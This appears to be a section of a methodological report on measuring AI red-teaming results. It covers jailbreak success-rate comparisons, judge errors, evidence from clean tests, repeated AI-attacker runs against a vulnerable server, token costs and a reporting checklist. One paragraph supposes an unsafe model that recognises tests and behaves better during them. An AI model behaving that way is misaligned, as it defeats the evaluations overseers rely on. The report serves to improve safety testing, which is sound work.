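### When two figures measure different things

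Two honest teams can also publish figures that shouldn't be compared. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for attack success rates. They treat a success rate as an estimate of something more general, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker gets a harmful answer. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the quantities being estimated are worth comparing and the tests measure them accurately. They call these conditions *conceptual coherence* and *measurement validity*.

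One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful. The established method refined its attack over 500 steps but then generated only one response. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap may come from the number of tries.

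Chouldechova and colleagues sent another Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though the two studies used different judges.

Cost per finding helps with this problem because extra tries cost money, but the comparison is reliable only if it includes all of each method's costs. Suppose each response costs one cent. The new method then costs $3.92 per request, or $4.40 per success, while the established one appears to cost about three cents per success. But that figure excludes the 500 steps of refinement. If each step also cost a cent, the established method would cost $16.16 per success, more than the new one.

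Dividing the number of findings by their cost doesn't correct the mistakes of the judge that counted them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies from the first system, compared with 76% and 16% for the second.

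At $1 per test, the true cost per failure is $2 for both systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per flag | $1.67 | $2.17 |
| Cost per confirmed failure, before review costs | $2.22 | $2.63 |

System B looks 30% more expensive to break than System A. System B would still look 18% more expensive if reviewers removed every false alarm, because the judge misses more of its failures and nobody reviews the ones the judge misses. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

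The requests can also be a poor measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that the earlier study had labelled as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. "Failures" on such requests are easy to find, so they lower the cost per finding without revealing much about safety.

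A single finding can still be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can show that a failure is possible, and a developer can fix that failure without comparing its cost per finding with anyone else's.

### What a clean result is worth

Cost per bug would badly understate the value of the testing in another of Kaner's stories. His team feared that one part of a popular product was unreliable, but the two testers assigned to it had found surprisingly few bugs. He asked a senior tester to check, who spent five weeks on it, found about five bugs, and reported that the others had done good work. That reassurance was most of what the company got for the five weeks. Partly because of it, the company shipped the product a day early, and it received few complaints.

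In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur offers a way to measure that confidence. The worth of a test depends on how differently it behaves on safe and unsafe systems, and not on how often it succeeds. Let *u* be the chance that one trial reveals a failure if the system is unsafe, and *s* the chance if it is acceptably safe. An acceptable system can still fail sometimes, so *s* needn't be zero. If a trial finds nothing, then

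discrimination = log<sub>2</sub>[(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *u*)]

The result is measured in *bits*. Each bit from a clean result halves the odds that the system is unsafe, and bits from independent trials add up. Kaur gives these examples, in which a trial is either one prompt or a whole campaign. The last column, calculated from the bits, is for a reader who initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

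| Clean result from | *u* | *s* | Evidence | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| One discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Five weakly discriminating campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 12% |

Passing all 520 prompts provides very little evidence that a system is safe, because even the unsafe system would probably pass them all. One campaign that distinguishes well between safe and unsafe systems provides more evidence than five that distinguish poorly, even though both kinds succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time. If a campaign also succeeded against safe systems 90% of the time, a clean result would provide no evidence.

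The campaign with the lower cost per finding can be the wrong one to choose. If a campaign that discriminates well between unsafe and acceptable systems and one that discriminates weakly each cost $5,000, both might cost about $5,600 per success against an unsafe system. Against an acceptable system, the discriminating campaign might cost $50,000 per success and the weakly discriminating one about $5,900. Across a mix of such systems, the weakly discriminating campaign will have the lower cost per finding, but it will be much worse at telling which systems are safe. It may still be a good way to find things to fix.

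A clean result can also be strong evidence when failures are common. If the unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, passing all 520 prompts gives 3.78 bits of evidence, while exactly one failure gives 2.77. Kaur correctly concludes that the clean result is stronger evidence, but both results favor the safe system, because the unsafe one would fail about five times on average. A reproduced failure does show that the system is capable of that failure, which no number of clean tests can rule out.

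#### How hard the rates are to estimate

Kaur says the rates in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real procedure. To estimate *u*, testers need to run their campaign on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the problem, and measure how often the campaign succeeds. Estimating *s* is harder, because somebody first has to establish that a model is acceptable. If testers know only an upper limit for *s*, they can use it to calculate a minimum for the discrimination.

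Errors in *u* affect the evidence from a clean result more than errors in *s* do. If *s* were really 50% instead of 10%, a clean result from the discriminating campaign would provide 2.32 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. If *u* were really 50% instead of 90%, it would provide 0.85 bits.

Good estimates of *u* are expensive. A team that broke ten out of ten reference models could claim with 95% confidence only that its campaign succeeds at least 74% of the time, which would reduce the evidence to 1.8 bits. To support a claim of 90%, it would need 29 successes in a row, which would cost $145,000 at $5,000 per campaign. The team could use the result many times, but it would need to repeat the measurement because attacks become less effective as developers patch against them.

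### Evidence per dollar

A team can use these rates to compare how much evidence tests provide per dollar. Suppose a fixed prompt costs five cents and a discriminating campaign costs $5,000. If the unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on half as many, Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean prompts provide the same 3.17 bits as one clean campaign. Those prompts cost $220. If the unsafe system fails on only 0.001%, it takes about 440,000 prompts, which cost $22,000.

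| Test | Evidence per $1,000, if clean |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, harm rate of 0.1% | 14.4 bits |
| Discriminating campaign | 0.63 bits |
| Fixed prompts, harm rate of 0.001% | 0.14 bits |
| Weakly discriminating campaign | 0.12 bits |

If its discrimination holds, the campaign is worse value than the prompts for common failures and better value for rare ones. The two methods break even when the unsafe system fails on about one prompt in 23,000. A weakly discriminating campaign at the same price is worse value than the prompts at both harm rates.

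The cost of reviewing false alarms would change the break-even point. A judge that flags 2.3% of harmless replies, like the one behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, would raise about 100 false alarms on 4,400 prompts and 10,000 on 440,000. At $10 per review, the total costs would rise to about $1,230 and $123,000. If the campaign's $5,000 already includes review, the break-even rate would be about one in 4,000. Similar prompts would also favour the campaign, because they would provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones.

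Kaur also gives a rule for how much evidence is enough to release a system. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe have to fall to 1 to 100. That takes 6.6 bits of evidence, which three clean, independent discriminating campaigns would provide for $15,000 in total. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would cost about $460 at a harm rate of 0.1% and $46,000 at 0.001%, excluding the cost of review.

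These comparisons are valid only if the prompts and campaigns test for the same kind of unsafe system. They also don't show what to repair, so evidence per dollar is more useful for deciding whether to release a system than for finding problems to fix.

Both methods work less well when a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Suppose an unsafe model recognises half of all tests and passes those, while a safe model behaves the same everywhere. The campaign's chance of success against the unsafe model falls from 90% to 45%, and a clean result provides 0.7 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. On fixed prompts, the unsafe model's failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same as the safe model's, so a clean result provides no evidence that the model is safe, however many prompts the team runs.

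## Whether another team would get the same figure

A second team checking a published cost per finding can ask whether it can trigger the reported failures again, whether a new campaign would find the same problems, and whether that campaign would cost the same per finding. Even if the team can trigger the failures again, a new campaign might find different problems or cost a different amount per finding.

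Suppose a chatbot has 100 flaws, and any $10,000 campaign has a 20% chance of finding each one. Two teams that each ran a campaign would find about 20 flaws apiece, at about $500 per flaw, and anyone with the right prompts could trigger those flaws again. But only about four flaws would be on both teams' lists. If the second team instead reran the first team's prompts for $200, it would get the same 20 flaws at $10 each, because it wouldn't have to search for them.

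A developer who wants to fix a flaw only needs to be able to trigger it. A developer who claims that testing covered the whole system needs different teams' lists of problems to match, and a manager setting a budget needs the teams' costs to match.

Two equally good teams can also get different figures by chance. If each spends $6,000, a gap at least as large as 12 findings to 6 ($500 against $1,000 per finding) would occur about 24% of the time.

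### Four hundred runs against one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured how much results vary when the target, prompt and harness stay the same. Four language models each made 100 attempts to break into a server with three deliberate weaknesses. Each attempt was limited to 25 steps, and all 400 took place within 60 hours in March 2026.

| Model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses | Most common reason for falling short | Average steps per run | Steps per full success |
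|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up early (8 runs) | 16.2 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Provider overload (39 runs) | 11.4 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Reached the step limit (23 runs) | 24.0 | 43 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | Declared the job finished too soon (52 runs) | 11.8 | 47 |

The last column, calculated from Erdem's figures, divides all the steps a model took by its number of full successes.

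The three weaknesses were present in every run, but GPT-4o-mini missed at least one of them in 44 of its 100 runs, which together followed 98 different sequences of attack stages. A team that ran the model only once could easily have published an incomplete list, even though each weakness on it was easy to trigger again.

Erdem cites a survey that found earlier studies typically made one to ten runs per model. If many teams each ran GPT-4o-mini ten times, about 95% of them would see between three and eight full successes. Their figures for steps per full success would therefore range from about 30 to 80 by chance alone. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target, and closer to 100 to detect medium-sized differences.

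#### When the provider fails

Claude's result needs a correction because Anthropic's servers ran short of capacity during its session and rejected 91 of 1,135 calls. The harness logged each rejected call as a refusal instead of retrying it, and ended the run if the rejection came after the first two steps. In an earlier draft, Erdem reported that Claude had refused on safety grounds in 42% of runs. A full reading of the logs showed that all 91 "refusals" were the same overload message, which arrived in about half a second, while real replies took two to five seconds.

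According to the published counts, overload affected 42 of Claude's 100 runs, three of which still succeeded in full. The other 58 successes must have come from the 58 unaffected runs, so Claude succeeded every time the provider's service worked. On those runs alone, it would rank above Gemini. Erdem treats 61% as an unbiased estimate because the overload had nothing to do with the model. That is a good reason to exclude the interrupted runs, but the 61% counts 39 of them as failures.

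Overload distorted the number of calls per full success much less, because most interrupted runs ended after about three steps. Claude used 18.6 calls per full success, only 16% more than the 16.1 steps in an average successful run. Interruptions late in long runs would have wasted more calls.

In a test of a chatbot's safeguards, the same logging mistake would count every overload as a refusal and make the chatbot look safer. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, avoids this problem by separating failures of the robot's control system from failures of the benchmark and of the model provider. Safety testers can use their logs to separate failures in the same way.

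### What else can change

Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on more than the model. Changing the test procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Cost per finding depends on all of these too, as well as on wages and prices.

Erdem warns that providers may update a hosted model's weights or safety training without notice, which may make it impossible to repeat a test exactly. A team can watch for this by sending the same small set of prompts at the start and end of a campaign, repeating each prompt several times because outputs vary even at the least random setting. It should also check the logs before blaming an update. Claude's success rate on one of the server's weaknesses fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, but the overload probably caused the drop.

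**The harness** contains many choices that a short description would leave out. Erdem meant to use the same low randomness setting for every model, but the calls to Anthropic omitted it, so they used a much higher default. The harness kept the whole conversation for qwen but only about the last ten messages for the other models. One attack tool saved its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with some of the work already done. Erdem estimates that this saved only 5 to 30 seconds per run, but in a test where searching takes a lot of time or money, saved results could make later findings appear to need very little of either.

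**The judge** affects the count directly. If a new version catches 90% of real failures instead of 76%, the team will confirm about 18% more failures from the same outputs. If the team keeps the outputs, it can score them with both versions and separate this effect from a change in the system.

**Run limits and stopping rules** affect how much a team spends on the same result. In 49 of its runs, GPT-4o-mini exploited all three weaknesses and then kept going until it reached the step limit. Stopping those runs at that point would have cut the cost without changing the number of successes. Irregular used limits of 100 steps for its cryptography task and 1,000 for its network task, which partly explains why a run of the network task cost ten times as much.

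Testers differ in skill and in what they already know. A team that has read the first report knows where to look, so it will probably need less time and money. Repeating the campaign with a new random seed tests the effect of chance, while using a new operator also tests the effect of skill, which made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests. Ideally, the original team would repeat the campaign with new seeds, and a second team would run it independently without having seen the first report.

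Fixes during testing remove the problems that were easiest to find. The simplest solution is to test a frozen copy of the system. If that isn't possible, the team can report spending and findings separately before and after each fix. Changes to the rules also call for separate reporting. In Anthropic's classifier campaigns, for example, the questions and rewards changed partway through.

### Falling prices

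The dollar cost per finding can also fall because tokens have become cheaper. In the earlier example, an automated run with $300 of tokens and $5,000 of review led to eight distinct findings. If tokens became 13 times cheaper, the token cost per finding would drop from $37.50 to $2.88 with no change in the tested system. The full cost per finding would drop only from $663 to $628, because the review would still cost $5,000.

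A thirteenfold fall in one year is realistic by some measures. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example from that research. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do roughly as well for $0.0004. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

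Most of the fall in prices comes from new models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 posted prices and found that existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting for the greater capability of newer models, Zhu estimated that the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task fell, but the token counts came from a single measurement and covered few of the cheapest models, so this doesn't contradict Roodman's estimate.

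These rates imply very different prices for Irregular's two hacking tasks a year later. The table assumes that nothing else affects the cost.

| Change over one year | Cryptography task | Network task |
|---|---|---|
| Original expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Same model, 7% cheaper | $209 | $900 |
| Price per token at constant capability, 40% lower | $134 | $579 |
| Same performance, 5 times cheaper | $45 | $193 |
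| Same performance, 13 times cheaper | $17 | $74 |

A team repeating the test with the same model should expect to pay nearly the original price. An attacker can switch to a cheaper model, so someone estimating an attacker's costs should treat the lower figures as a real increase in risk. Someone tracking safeguards should instead convert both tests to the same prices, because the target is no weaker than before. The last two rows are the least certain because they are based on benchmark trends in subjects such as mathematics and science, not hacking.

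Prices can also push the figure up. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models grew and did more reasoning. A team that always tests with the newest model might therefore report a rising cost per finding even if the target hasn't changed.

#### Why token counts aren't enough

Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside dollars so that readers can adjust for new prices. That works for a single model, but the amount of work a token represents varies between models. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced about 19 times as many output tokens per call as GPT-6.1-Sol, yet its learning and testing cost $739 in total, compared with $1,911 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Rankings by tokens and by dollars can therefore differ, as they did for the attacking models in *ASPIRE*.

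A model's settings can also change the figure. When *OpenRUA* (2026), another robotics study, increased the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra, the median output per turn rose from 90 to 122 tokens, but the cost per success fell from $19.10 to $14.40. One harness provided a running token total, but the other recorded only a total for each episode, so *OpenRUA* had to estimate how those tokens were spread over the turns.

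Testers should publish token counts together with the model version, its settings and the date of the price list. Input, output and cached tokens need separate counts because they often have different prices. A reader can then convert an old result to new prices instead of guessing from a single total in dollars or tokens.

### Repeating a test whose contents are secret

Erdem could publish all 400 logs because the target was a practice server with simple, deliberate flaws. A team that has found a reliable way to get weapons advice from a public chatbot can't safely do the same, because its prompts would help people who want the advice as well as other testers. The developer would then block the prompts, so later testers might not be able to reproduce the result. But if the team publishes nothing, readers have to trust its count. There are several partial solutions.

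**Sealed test sets** are collections of prompts that an independent body holds under controlled access, as Kaur recommends. Developers can't train a model to pass prompts they have never seen. But a provider may see the prompts when someone tests its hosted model, so the holder needs either an agreement about logs or a supply of new prompts. Another team also can't use a sealed set to reproduce the money or effort needed to find an attack, because somebody has already done the search.

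An independent team can answer all three questions by repeating the work, but this requires another campaign and the same access to the system. It also reduces the conflict of interest when developers test their own products, which Kaur says better methods alone can't resolve. To save money, an outsider could choose one stratum at random for a second team to repeat after the first has finished.

A trusted third party can then compare the two confidential lists and publish only the counts. In the example at the start of this section, each team found 20 flaws and four appeared on both lists. Ecologists use the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same method gives an estimate of 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 flaws, of which the teams have found 36. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap.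 The comparison also requires both teams to use the same rule for duplicates.

If a team publishes only the number of problems it found, readers can check the arithmetic and compare costs, but they can't judge whether the findings are real. The team can also publish a cryptographic hash of its full list, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the list. An auditor who later sees the list can then confirm that the team hasn't altered it. Even counts can help attackers, who can use a low cost per jailbreak to decide which system to try first.

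### A reporting checklist

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting null results, with one copy filled in for each harm category and model. It covers the procedure, the statistical limits and the claim the result supports, as well as the trial counts and positive control described earlier. None of the fields records what the testing cost.

That cost has to include failed runs. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, between 83% and 99% of the spending on each model went to tasks it never solved.

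The checklist below keeps the parts of Kaur's template that matter most for cost and adds the missing fields. The example fills it in for the personal data stratum of the invented report in the section on risk categories.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | System, version and exclusions | Customer chatbot 3.2, text only |
| Stratum | Risk category and threat model | Personal data, stranger with a free account |
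| Trial unit | What counts as one independent test | One eight-hour campaign with a fresh start; 6 campaigns, 5 with findings |
| Total spending | Every cost, including failed runs | $6,000: testers $2,880 (48 hours), review $2,250, share of harness $750, tokens $120 |
| Unproductive spending | Cost of campaigns with no finding | $1,000 |
| Review | Reports and minutes | 75 reports, 1,500 minutes |
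| Findings | Confirmed and distinct | 30 confirmed, 12 distinct |
| Duplicate rule | Rule and who applies it | Same cause; an engineer outside the test team |
| Severity | Scale, grader and counts | 0 critical, 4 serious, 8 minor; graded by an outside reviewer |
| Stopping rule | Rule set in advance, and spending since the last finding | Six campaigns of eight hours; $1,300 since the last finding |
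| Control test | Success against a known problem | Found a planted leak in 9 of 10 campaigns, which had a separate budget |
| Versions and settings | Attacking model, judge and harness | Exact version names, randomness and reasoning settings, step limits |
| Tokens and prices | Counts by type, with price date | 30 million input at $2 per million, 10 million output at $6; prices of 2 November 2026 |
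| Interruptions | Provider errors and how the harness handled them | 14 rejected calls, all retried |
| Dates and fixes | Test period and changes to the system | 2–13 November 2026; no changes |
| Withheld material | What is secret and who can check it | Prompts; hash published, full list with an outside auditor |
| Result | Cost per distinct finding, with a range | $500, 95% range about $290 to $970 |

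The range assumes that the findings are independent. If a stratum had no findings but enough independent trials, the last row would instead give the lower bound from the rule of three. Kaur's fields on how well the procedure detects known problems would then matter most.

Suppose a second team tests the same frozen chatbot and reports $615 per finding. Its entry also shows 48 hours of testing, the same review and harness costs, and 12 distinct findings. However, it paid its testers $90 an hour instead of $60 and paid half as much per token. At the first team's prices, it would have spent $500 per finding. The third party could compare the two lists to see whether both teams found the same 12 problems.
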